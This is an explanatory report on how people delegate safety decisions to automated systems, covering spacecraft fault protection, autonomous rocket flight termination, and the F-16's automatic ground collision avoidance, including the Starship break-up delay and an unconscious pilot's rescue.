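Testing may miss such flaws, and flaws that have been fixed can return unnoticed. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Cancro and Trela, 2009) describes a test, run before the launch of two NASA solar observatories, in which a simulated clock failure left the spacecraft unresponsive. The team fixed the software and it passed the test, but they did not repeat the test on later versions because it was not on the list of essential tests. The flaw returned, and the team discovered it only because colleagues happened to use the old test to check a simulator.

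### Remote Agent: software that made its own plans

Fixed rules work best in situations described in advance. In May 1999 NASA tried another approach on Deep Space 1, a small probe for testing new technology. NASA gave the probe's Remote Agent software goals, such as running the ion engine and photographing asteroids for navigation, and the software worked out the steps. Its planner arranged the activities so that they did not compete for power or require the craft to point two ways at once, and its executive turned the plan into commands. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of how the spacecraft should behave and inferred which part had failed.

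The experiment began on 17 May, and the ground team fed in simulated faults. When a camera appeared to be stuck on, the software replaced its plan with one that allowed for the camera. The next morning, the team saw that the ion engine was still running after the software should have turned it off. The software had not crashed, and the rest of the spacecraft was healthy. The team ended the run and found the cause by late afternoon.

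Two parts of the executive ran at the same time and sent each other signals. Because the code lacked a safeguard, one part could check for a signal, find none, and start waiting just after the other had sent it. Each part then waited indefinitely for the other. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which part acts first. It had not caused any failures in thousands of runs on the ground.

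The engineers did not change the code because the same coincidence was unlikely to recur in a short run. They wrote a six-hour scenario covering the remaining goals, and on 21 May the software completed it, so the experiment met all its objectives. Two years earlier, other NASA researchers had used a program that explores every possible order of events to find an error of the same type elsewhere in the executive. Using that method on the whole executive might have helped more than thousands of extra test runs.

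People kept two protections throughout. The probe's conventional fault protection stayed active underneath Remote Agent, and a single command could switch the experiment off.

### What people have delegated more recently

The European Space Agency (ESA) has been looking for less drastic ways for spacecraft to suspend operations. In 2023 it was lowering the orbit of Sentinel-1B, a radar satellite whose instrument had lost power. The thrusters wore unevenly, and in July a burn disturbed the satellite enough to trigger safe mode. *Expect the best, plan for the worst* (Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell, 2025) explains that Sentinel-1B could not manoeuvre in safe mode and that restoring it typically took a full working day. During that time, the satellite could not have avoided debris in its path.

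The flight team therefore added a milder rule with a lower threshold. The original rule triggers safe mode when one of the spinning wheels that steady the satellite passes 385 radians per second. The team began its simulations of the new rule at 250. When a wheel passes the lower limit, the software stops the burn, blocks any others in the queue and turns off the thrusters, but leaves the satellite ready to manoeuvre. The original rule remains as a backup. People can disable the new rule before a collision-avoidance manoeuvre, presumably because a burn cut short might then be worse than a rough one. Sintes Arroyo and colleagues report that the new rule reduced interruptions and recovery times, and ESA intends to use it on other Sentinel-1 satellites.

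JPL has let software make some choices about where a spacecraft looks. In July 2025 it tested this on a small commercial satellite. The satellite photographed the ground ahead, and the software identified clouds and worked out where to point the main instrument, all within about 90 seconds. No one on the ground could approve each choice in that time, but a wrong choice would lose only a picture.

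During a long drive, small errors add up in the estimated position of Perseverance, a NASA rover on Mars. Once its software could no longer rule out a nearby hazard, the rover used to stop and wait for people to work out where it was, which could take until the next day. Since February 2026, it has been able to find its position by matching its own pictures with maps made from orbit.

In December 2025 JPL also let an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, plan two of the Perseverance rover's drives. Claude examined images and slope data from orbit and proposed a chain of waypoints, a task people normally do. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a detailed simulation of the rover and made small changes before sending them. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. The planning took place on Earth and required human approval. The communication delay to Mars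 left time for this, because a rover that receives instructions about once a day is not held up by a few hours of checking.

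## Rockets that decide when to destroy themselves

A rocket that veers off course after lift-off may threaten a town within seconds, and unlike a Mars rover, it has no safe state in which to wait for help. If its engines are switched off, it falls with its remaining fuel on board. Large rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, usually explosive charges that tear open the fuel tanks so that the rocket breaks up before it can reach anyone. For decades, a person on the ground fired those charges. Since 2017, US launch companies have increasingly left the decision to a computer on the rocket, which applies rules that people wrote before the launch.

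### The officer at the console

At US launch ranges, the mission flight control officer decides whether to destroy a rocket in flight. Phipps describes the job in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*. The officer watches tracking data on a display and compares the rocket's path with the planned one and with the zones to protect. If the rocket breaks the limits, the officer sends an "arm" command and then a "destruct" command. This sets off charges that disperse the propellant and end the thrust, and the debris falls within a controlled area. This is a veto arrangement because the rocket flies on unless the officer stops it.

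The officer depends on radars, command transmitters and antennas that receive telemetry, the measurements a rocket sends by radio. Faults in this equipment can mislead the officer. In May 2017 a safety officer in New Zealand destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron after losing contact with it. The company later traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment, according to a 2023 article on flight termination by the journalist O'Callaghan in Aerospace America.

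People may also choose not to act. In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket drifted off course and crashed near a village, killing six people by the official count and hundreds by independent reports. The rocket had a termination system, but the retired US Air Force officer Wayne Eleazer told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it because it feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

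### What a few seconds cost

A key measure of danger is the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its thrust ended at that moment. This point stays ahead of the rocket and moves faster as the rocket gains speed. Safety staff draw limits on the map that the impact point must not cross. Thrust doesn't end until some time after a crossing, so each limit must be set some distance from the people it protects.

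Suppose, with invented numbers, that the impact point is moving towards a coastal town at 2 kilometres per second. Ignoring the spread of debris, a five-second response needs a limit 10 kilometres short of the town, while a one-second response needs only 2 kilometres. Later in the climb, when the impact point moves at 10 kilometres per second, these distances grow to 50 and 10 kilometres. A slower response therefore leaves a straying rocket less room to recover before it must be destroyed.

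Published figures for the time saved look inconsistent. Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight, while a computer needs milliseconds. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* gives three to five seconds for the whole abort, leaving only 2.5 for reading the data and deciding. NASA's 2019 presentation *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* says that removing the officer gains three to five seconds, which allows wider limits.

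The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, offers a way to reconcile these figures. Its *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) measures the delay from the moment the rocket breaks a limit until the abort takes effect, for example when the thrust reaches zero. Hardware typically accounts for less than a second of that, and the person usually for the largest and least certain part. Three to five seconds is therefore best read as the total delay when an officer makes the decision, and 2.5 seconds as the officer's share. "Milliseconds" describes only the computer's decision. The sensors and the engine shutdown still take a fraction of a second, so automation probably saves a little less than three to five seconds.

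In 1998 a Titan IV lost control about 40 seconds after lift-off, and the manual destruct command came at 45 seconds. That delay of about five seconds fits the upper figure.

Delay can also lead officers to destroy a rocket too soon. In Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*, Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who then directed NASA's Kennedy Space Center, argued that a person may destroy a rocket near the edge of its corridor when it is already steering back. A fast enough computer, he said, can detect the correction and hold off. The FAA guidance gives his argument some support, since it mentions officers trained to send the destruct command before the rocket reaches the limit.

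### Inside the automatic system

Simpson, in *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, describes the prototype that NASA developed in the 2000s. It repeats the following cycle throughout the flight:

1. Satellite-navigation receivers and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, supply the rocket's position and velocity.
2. Each processor checks these data and selects one navigation solution.
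3. The processor works out the phase of flight, such as lift-off or the burnout of the first stage.
4. It compares the position, the impact point and other values with the mission's rules.
5. It votes on whether to arm and fire the charges, and a separate circuit counts the votes.

The designers kept the system as independent of the rocket's own equipment as was practical. A rocket may go off course because its guidance system has the wrong position, and a monitor that used the same sensors would have the same error. The interfering Patriot radars had this weakness. Satellite-navigation receivers are not fully independent of one another either, because they all rely on signals from the same satellites. Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so they provide a better cross-check.

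The rules fall into four main types:

| Type of rule | What the computer checks | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Whether the position or impact point has left a corridor or entered a forbidden zone | The impact point drifts towards a town |
| Gate | Whether the rocket is fit to cross a line | The rocket nears a populated coast with too little thrust to reach orbit |
| Threshold | Whether a measured value has passed its limit | The rocket turns too fast |
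| Green time | How long the rocket has flown without valid tracking data | Every receiver loses its signal |

Gates matter because a rocket can be on course and still be about to fail. At the last gate before orbit, the FAA guidance calls for a check that the rocket can reach an orbit whose lowest point is above 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres). A gate can also move along the planned route during the flight to detect a rocket that is heading the right way but has fallen behind schedule.

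### Why some violations trigger a wait

When a rocket's tracking data stop, nobody on board or on the ground can tell why. Destroying the rocket would needlessly put ships and aircraft at risk if a sensor has failed and the rocket is flying normally, but waiting is dangerous if it is out of control. Under the green-time rule, the computer starts a countdown when the data stop and fires the charges if the countdown reaches zero before the data return.

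One method the FAA accepts is to end the countdown before the impact point could reach a limit. Suppose the impact point is 60 kilometres from a limit when the data stop, and the worst turn could bring it closer by 3 kilometres per second. It cannot cross the limit for 20 seconds. If the charges need one second to take effect, the green time is 19 seconds. Engineers have traditionally calculated these times before launch for each moment of the flight. Cherry and Russett report in *Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) Operational Release (OR) Comparison* that the third release of the US government's shared software can calculate them in real time.

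This timer destroys the rocket after seconds of silence. Cassini's command-loss timer also treated silence as a possible fault, but it waited days and then started a search for a working radio.

Falling debris is another reason to wait. The written rules set out in advance when destroying a rocket is less dangerous than letting it fly on. If data are lost while the rocket is over a populated area, the FAA guidance advises waiting to destroy it until a normally flying rocket would no longer endanger the people below. In 2011, officials at Vandenberg in California blew up an unarmed Minuteman missile that had turned inland instead of heading over the Pacific. Nobody was hurt, but Burton Catledge, an Air Force colonel at the time, recalled that they could not confirm whether anyone was beneath it.

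### What a tied vote implies

In NASA's prototype, a majority of processors could fire the charges, and a tie also fired them. With two processors, one vote was therefore enough. Suppose each processor wrongly votes to fire on one healthy flight in 1,000 and misses one dangerous failure in 1,000, independently of the other:

| Rule for a tie | Destroys a healthy rocket | Spares a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
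| Fire | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
| Hold fire | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 |

The designers accepted many more lost rockets in exchange for far fewer errant rockets that escape destruction. This is reasonable when the rocket is over the sea and carries only a satellite. However, the figures make both rules look more reliable than they are, because processors that run the same software with the same mission rules can make the same mistake at the same time.

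Like the prototype, flight termination systems for uncrewed rockets generally protect more strongly against failing to destroy the rocket than against destroying it by mistake, according to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024). Many unrecoverable errors in the system itself lead to the rocket's destruction.

### The legal limits on risk

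US law expresses the public's protection as limits on expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure if it took place many times. The main limits in the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the government's online text of the regulations as of August 2026, are:

| Who or what is at risk | Limit per launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 0.0001 expected casualties |
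| Staff of neighbouring operations as a group | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 in a million chance of a hit by dangerous debris |

An invented example shows how much depends on the charges. A rocket has a 2% chance of veering towards a city, and a crash there would cause 0.5 casualties on average. Without a termination system, the expected number is

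0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

which is a hundred times the limit for the public as a whole. Now add a system that works 99.9% of the time and suppose that debris from a destroyed rocket causes 0.002 casualties on average:

0.02 × (0.999 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.00005

The launch now carries half the permitted risk. If the termination system worked only 99% of the time, the risk would be about 0.00014, too high for the company to launch. The regulations therefore also set standards for the system, which are strictest where a failure could do the most harm. NASA's 2019 presentation gives a requirement of 99.9% reliability, demonstrated with 95% confidence.

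The limits still permit some danger to the public for the sake of the mission. They also apply to each launch separately, so the yearly risk grows with the number of launches. The range at Cape Canaveral in Florida was aiming for 48 launches a year by 2020. If each had carried the maximum permitted risk, the range could have expected about one casualty every 200 years.

Once a rocket has to abort, the main aim under the FAA guidance changes from completing the mission to ending the flight without harm, which comes close to a strict priority order. Before that point, the rules leave room for a rocket that has strayed to keep flying if it can still do something useful. In 2018, an Ariane 5 flew in the wrong direction over the town of Kourou in French Guiana and still delivered two satellites to orbit, although lower than planned. People had to weigh the value of such a flight against the risk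 to the town, and with an automatic system they have to do so before launch.

### Where people remain

Howard Schindzielorz, chief engineer of the Air Force wing that ran the Florida range, said in 2017 that the new system "essentially shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process". Herman reports in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* that flight analysts on the range's safety staff develop the mission rules. On licensed commercial launches, the company must determine the limits and show the FAA how it did so.

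The result is the mission data load, a file with the rules for one particular flight. Analysts test it against simulated flights, including normal ones and malfunctions. Simpson lists a standard set of 20 simulations for two rockets. In one simulation, the rocket never tips over from the vertical. In others, it tumbles, loses all its data at lift-off or fails to ignite its second stage. The Space Force requires a validation campaign for each company's data load, with its own timeline and test cases, according to *Flight Termination System*, a document portal of SLD 30, the unit at Vandenberg. On launch day, people still confirm that the rocket has a good file, that the weather is acceptable and that the range is clear.

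People delegate the decision to destroy an autonomous rocket before launch, and after lift-off they can only watch. NASA's list of equipment for such a rocket no longer includes a receiver for destruct commands, so nobody can order the rocket's destruction or call it off. Telemetry helps people follow the flight and, if necessary, investigate it afterwards.

Automating the decision to destroy a rocket requires safety staff to put an experienced officer's judgement into numbers. Simpson wrote that the software had to "emulate a Range Safety officer's mind" and that no requirements for this existed. For example, an officer may recognise erratic flight from almost any odd sign, while a computer needs a definition, such as a turning rate, a growing wobble or an impact point that has stopped moving. The FAA considers good numerical rules far more reliable than a person's judgement for this decision.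 That seems right for failures somebody has thought of. In other failures, a person might notice something that no rule covers, but would have only three to five seconds to make sense of it.

The shift also makes mistakes made on the ground harder to correct. The faulty command that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor went unnoticed for five months, and an error in a mission data load could also stay hidden until a flight exposed it. Cherry and Russett advise companies to use the third release of the shared software partly because it corrects errors and deficiencies in the first two.

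However, the automatic system removes the problem of supervising several vehicles at once. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy can land two boosters in Florida at the same time, which Spaceflight Now suggested could overwhelm a manual system. With the automatic system, each booster has its own computer.

### From a van to a Falcon 9

NASA's engineers first tested the prototype in 2005 in a van, which they drove around Kennedy Space Center with a speed limit and boundaries as the rules. They then tested it in a light aircraft. In a 2006 test on a small research rocket, one type of navigation receiver lost its signal at ignition and never recovered it, but the rules performed as expected.

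In March 2007 the prototype flew on SpaceX's Falcon 1, with no control over the rocket's charges. The engineers had deliberately drawn a forbidden zone across the normal route. Both processors issued the commands to arm and fire when the impact point entered the zone and withdrew them when it left. They also issued the commands when the rocket broke a moving-gate rule meant to catch erratic flight.

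On the same flight, faulty data from one receiver led one of the processors to detect first-stage burnout and second-stage ignition too early. Rules can depend on the phase of flight, so a processor with the wrong phase may apply the wrong rules. Since a tie fires the charges, such an error in a two-processor system could in principle destroy a healthy rocket. NASA planned to combine satellite and inertial data on the next test, which would reduce the effect of a single bad receiver.

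The first system with authority to destroy its rocket flew on 19 February 2017, on a Falcon 9 carrying supplies to the International Space Station. Versions of it had already flown on several launches in "shadow" mode, making decisions that had no effect. The flight went smoothly, but Brigadier General Wayne Monteith, who oversaw the launch, later described it as "very tense" and noted that he had approved the system himself.

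The Space Force then required every user of its Florida and California ranges to switch to automatic systems by 1 October 2025, to save money, make the ranges more resilient and increase their capacity. A launch with a human-commanded system needed about 16 range systems, according to an estimate in Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, and one with an automatic system needs about five. Companies also had to move to the FAA's current launch regulations by 9 March 2026, and ExecutiveGov lists SpaceX, Blue Origin and Rocket Lab among those that did.

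### Starship's delayed break-up

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from the coast of Texas. Foust (2023), in *Starship after the dust settles*, reports what the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, said about the flight nine days later. According to Musk, the rocket lost its steering after 85 seconds, eventually began to tumble, and took about 40 seconds to break up after the destruct command. MyRGV (2023), a local news site, reports that the flight ended after 3 minutes and 59 seconds and quotes Musk as calling the delay "way too long".

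Accounts of the delay differ. Levin and Grush (2023), in *SpaceX is barred from launching missions from its Texas base*, report that Musk put it at nearly a minute. A delay of 40 seconds would put the command at about 3 minutes and 19 seconds into the flight. Charlie Garcia, an engineer who studied the video frame by frame, saw gas venting just after three minutes and thought the charges might have caused it. If so, the longer figure is closer. SpaceX had told the FAA on the day of the flight that the system "activated as intended", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD* (2023).

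Accounts also differ on who gave the command. Foust writes that controllers did, but the FAA (2023) told SpaceX in a letter that the automatic system issued it. SpaceX gave the same account and added that all the detonators fired as expected. According to the letter, the "unexpected delay" came after the activation, so the fault seems to lie in the charges and not in the software's decision. The delay was roughly ten times as long as the few seconds saved by automating the decision.

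On either figure for the delay, the rocket flew without steering for at least a minute and a half before the computer acted. That may not have been a mistake, because the rules are there to protect people on the ground, and a rocket over the Gulf of Mexico could presumably fly without steering for some time without breaking a limit.

Nobody was reported hurt, and the atmosphere probably helped to tear the vehicle apart. Donald Edberg, a professor of launch vehicle design, told O'Callaghan that a rocket heading in a different direction could have crashed and injured or killed people. O'Callaghan also points to the danger of the same failure just after lift-off, with thousands of spectators nearby. Musk's remedy was a longer detonating cord. The FAA required SpaceX to take 63 corrective actions before flying again, including more analysis and testing of the safety system.

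The system has activated again in later failures. Doc.surf's *range safety*, an unsigned reference page, lists Starship's seventh flight, in 2025, as the latest confirmed activation on a US rocket as of February that year. An activation alone is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the system also activated in 2023 and the rocket still took too long to break apart.

### When people are on board

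The FAA's risk limits don't cover people on the rocket, so a system built to meet them can protect the public very well and still seriously endanger a crew. On the Space Shuttle, which had no escape rocket, a destruct command would probably have killed the astronauts. Cabana recalled that crews used to visit the safety officers before a launch and show them pictures of their children.

An accidental explosion would leave a crew no time to escape, so a NASA bulletin (2023) requires the charges on a crewed rocket to stay safe after any two faults. An accidental firing would then take three independent faults. At the invented error rate used above, the chance of that is one in a billion, instead of one in 500. Each added unit is another that could fire by mistake, so the protection has to be inside every unit. Space Force rules require some of the same safeguards, such as an arming switch, but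 allow companies to put the switch in ground equipment that protects only the people working around the rocket before launch.

Under NASA's 2024 guidance, designers of crewed systems must also consider a delay before destruction and whether people should be able to override the computer. Either one takes away some of the time that automation gained for protecting the public. If a capsule needs three seconds to get clear, the response time in the coastal-town example grows from one second to four, so the limit moves back from 2 kilometres to 8, close to where it was when an officer made the decision.

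## Fighter jets that take control from the pilot to avoid the ground

In some fighter jets, a computer protects the pilot by taking over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, whereas an automatic system that protects the public from a crewed rocket can endanger the crew. The jet's system is meant to prevent accidents in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft. The US military calls these accidents "controlled flight into terrain", although the pilot may be unable to control the aircraft.

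Some of these pilots are concentrating on a target or have too much to do. Others have lost track of which way is up, a condition called spatial disorientation, and some have fainted in hard turns. In a turn at 8 g, a pilot's body weighs eight times as much as normal, and blood drains from the brain.

US Air Force F-16s had 34 such accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these accidents. Another AFRL article gives the same share of deaths but roughly half of F-16 losses, possibly because the 26% figure also covers other aircraft. The share of deaths is probably so high because pilots who don't notice the ground don't know they need to eject, unlike pilots whose engine fails.

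### Why a warning is not enough

Aircraft have long carried systems that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, credit these systems with preventing many accidents in aviation generally. But a study of fighter and attack aircraft in 2005–06 found that the accident rate had not changed, even though the armed services had added many warning systems. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an alarm, and a disoriented one may steer the wrong way.

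Warnings have a timing problem even when the pilot is alert. In 1997 an American and Swedish team measured how late a recovery must start for pilots not to find it premature. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier designers had measured danger by height above the ground, but the team found that time was a better measure. Pilots objected if a recovery began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment a hard pull-up could still clear the ground.

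An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a ground warning and begin a proper recovery. A warning early enough to work therefore comes at least half a second earlier than the pilot wants, and pilots tend to switch off equipment that bothers them. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a ground warning that is free of nuisance, and that the recovery itself has to be automatic.

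### From prediction to pull-up

AFRL, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin spent three decades developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on Air Force F-16s in 2014. It works as follows:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. Software predicts the aircraft's path, using a model of how it would fly an emergency recovery.
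3. The software draws a profile of the ground ahead from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile, leaving a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the model.
5. When the two touch, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again.

All the margins for error have to fit inside the 1.5 seconds that pilots will tolerate. If the map were less accurate, the engineers would have to choose between starting recoveries too early and sometimes starting them too late.

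A fighter needs only one manoeuvre because its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb. Slower aircraft need at least three, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions of the system. These aircraft can climb straight ahead or while turning left or right, and the software has to work out which path clears the ground.

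By the autumn of 2010, testers had made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. By the usual statistical rule, this record makes a failure rate above about 1 in 560 recoveries unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about situations the testers did not think to try.

### Three requirements, with the crash last

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's own magazine, gives the system's requirements in order of priority:

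1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation. The system may act only when it has to.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The purpose of the system can reasonably come last because almost every flight ends safely without it. The 34 accidents in DefenceTalk's figures come to about 2.6 a year. If the fleet made 260,000 flights a year (an invented number), that would be one accident per 100,000 flights. A system that prevented all of them, but flew a jet that was in no danger into the ground once in 100,000 flights, would cause as many accidents as it prevented.

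The second requirement ranks above the third because pilots can turn the system off. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If a version that intervened more readily could prevent all of them, but annoyed one pilot in ten into switching it off, it would prevent only 90%. The FAA VAIL Project adds that repeated nuisance activations (interventions when there is no real danger) could distract or disorient a pilot.

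Taken literally, this is a strict priority order, in which no number of prevented crashes could justify any harm. No engineer can promise zero harm, so the ranking mainly means that the system should do nothing when the data are doubtful. Some mission software goes further and ranks its rules formally. NASA's prototype for destroying rockets had the opposite default and fired the charges on a tied vote. An errant rocket threatens people who have no other protection, while a fighter usually has a pilot who is flying it well.

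### When the sensors disagree

The FAA VAIL Project gives the example of a system that inhibits itself when it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude (its orientation in the air).

Suppose a jet is descending through cloud near a mountain. One sensor indicates that it is upright, and another that it is upside down. A hard pull lifts an upright aircraft away from the ground but drives an inverted one into it. If the autopilot used the wrong sensor, it would roll the jet onto its back and then pull. Suppose also that each sensor is equally likely to be right, and that the jet is too low for anyone to correct a mistake:

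| Pilot | If the system acts | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and in control | Half die | All survive |
| Unconscious | Half die | All die |

If one in ten pilots in this situation is unconscious, five in ten will die if the system takes control and one in ten will die if it does nothing. Taking control is the better choice only when more than half of the pilots are incapacitated. That is unlikely here, because the attitude data used to predict the collision may be wrong, which makes the prediction weak evidence that the pilot is incapacitated.

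The rule takes away an unconscious pilot's 50% chance of survival. A system that could detect whether the pilot was awake might do better, but none of the five steps above includes that check.

### An unconscious pilot over Arizona

In May 2016 a foreign trainee with the call sign "Ocho" was practising air combat in an F-16 with the Arizona Air National Guard. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was flying another F-16. The Air Force later declassified the video from the trainee's cockpit display, and The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) gives the main figures.

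The trainee fainted in a turn that reached 8.4 g. His jet began to fall from 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) at full afterburner. It was upside down, with its nose 55 degrees below the horizon, according to *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association. O'Sullivan radioed "Two, recover!" three times and got no response. At about 8,700 feet and 650 knots (1,200 kilometres per hour), Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled up. Shapiro reports that the jet descended below 4,400 feet.

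At that speed and angle, the jet was losing roughly 900 feet per second. By a rough calculation, a 5 g pull-out from such a dive takes nearly 4,000 feet, plus whatever the aircraft loses while it rolls upright. That fits the two altitudes, and it explains why the recovery had to begin while the jet was still so high and why a pilot who waited until the ground looked close would have been too late.

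The trainee woke during the recovery. He told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that he was confused for a second, saw the ground and began to pull. According to Lockheed Martin, his pull added to the automatic one, so he deserves some of the credit. Without the system, though, he would have lost another 900 feet during that second of confusion and would still have had to work out that he was upside down. O'Sullivan did not know whether the student or the computer had saved the aircraft until he saw the video after landing.

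AOPA reports that the trainee needed perhaps 30 seconds to bring the jet fully under control. Auto GCAS returns control without waiting for the pilot to be ready, whereas Garmin Autoland keeps control until the aircraft has landed. If the trainee had stayed unconscious, nobody would have been flying the jet once Auto GCAS returned control, and the system would presumably have had to act again in the next dive.

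### Pilots saved and crashes not prevented

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count, which Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave at a defence conference. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the figure on 2 December 2026. It comes from the manufacturer and may not be recent, because Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same one. AFRL's count, also undated, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining years of service, and both counts already exceed that.

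The FAA VAIL Project states that the F-16 has not had an accident of the kind the system is meant to prevent in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed it. If the twelve saves since 2014 are a fair guide, there would have been about one crash a year without the system, and the chance of avoiding one for eight years by luck would be about 1 in 3,000. But the claim comes from people promoting the technology and depends on which aircraft and accidents they count.

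Auto GCAS can't prevent every crash. The Aviationist points out that it cannot move the throttle, so it may be unable to recover an aircraft that first needs to reduce power. It also needs a working aircraft. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that an F-16C that crashed in a South Korean field in 2023 had partially lost power, which is a different kind of accident from those Auto GCAS is meant to prevent.

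In 2001 Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their F-16, which had no automatic ground-avoidance system, flew into the ground. Their squadron's commander later said that an automatic recovery could have saved them.

Engineers had a working version by the early 1990s, but the programme stalled. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed it in 2003, found that the accident data did not include flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates. He added the hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from neither combat nor mechanical failure. In interviews with pilots, researchers heard that some decision-makers believed good pilots don't crash.

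The system has since spread to the F-35, and the Israeli air force will soon install it on its F-16s. The US Navy is about to begin fitting it to its F/A-18 Super Hornets and EA-18 Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### What pilots thought of it

The slides of *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describe "fierce resistance" from pilots to Auto GCAS. Researchers began studying pilots' attitudes before the system entered service. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues recruited 15 test pilots, all of whom had flown with the system and who had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The researchers gave the pilots an online questionnaire, interviewed them, watched test missions and attended pilots' gatherings.

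*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the main reason test pilots gave for trusting Auto GCAS was that it avoided nuisance activations, or false alarms. They also liked that it was reliable in tests and used a manoeuvre they knew from their training. Eleven pilots marked on a graph how their trust compared with the system's ability. Most had trusted it too little at first, but with experience their trust rose to slightly below the right level.

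Reputation affected pilots' trust in Auto GCAS before they had flown with it. Some had heard that it didn't work because a jet had crashed, but that jet did not have the system. Others believed they had flown with Auto GCAS but had used another system, an easy mistake because several had similar names. Pilots who thought well of the engineers trusted the system more beforehand, and pilots were more willing to believe a fellow pilot than a manager. Some thought the system would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves.

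These findings come from people who had helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too favourable. Interviews also cannot establish what caused the trust.

The evidence from operational pilots dates from after the system entered service. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that AFRL began a four-year field study and sent out a large survey in April 2015. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analyses answers that 142 active-duty F-16 pilots gave shortly after the system was introduced. Only about 12% of the pilots surveyed had experienced an activation, so most were judging the system by what they had heard, read or learned in training.

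Mark Skoog, a NASA manager who worked on the system, described a "complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction. If he is right, being rescued can't have been the main reason pilots changed their minds, because so few had been. News of the first rescue, over Syria, came only in February 2015, several months after the system was introduced. The absence of nuisance activations may have been enough.

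### Who should have the last word

Pilots learn to make life-or-death decisions themselves, and many objected to a computer that could take the controls from them. Their objection was reasonable, because a pilot who dives steeply at a target knows the dive is deliberate, and an unwanted climb could spoil the attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire.

The designers replied that Auto GCAS acts late, acts briefly and leaves the pilot an override. Test pilots confirmed in interviews that it never acts sooner than they would. When asked for the highest level of automation they would accept on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, 65% of the pilots chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then tells the person. Among 15 of the system's engineers, 80% chose the same level.

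Because the pilot can override it, Auto GCAS resembles a veto arrangement, and this veto is more useful than the one the Patriot crews had. An alert F-16 pilot can usually see the ground and knows what the aircraft was supposed to be doing, so the pilot has a basis for overruling the computer. If the pilot has fainted, the recovery goes ahead without an override. A disoriented pilot is the difficult case, because a pilot convinced that the jet is climbing might override a correct recovery. Removing the override would prevent this, but it would also leave an alert pilot unable to stop a wrong manoeuvre.

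Test pilots also disagreed about whether the cockpit display should warn them by default before an automatic recovery. The warning consists of two arrowheads that move towards each other as the jet nears the ground and meet when the recovery begins. It gives the pilot a chance to pull up first, but a pilot could also use it as a gauge for flying closer to the ground.

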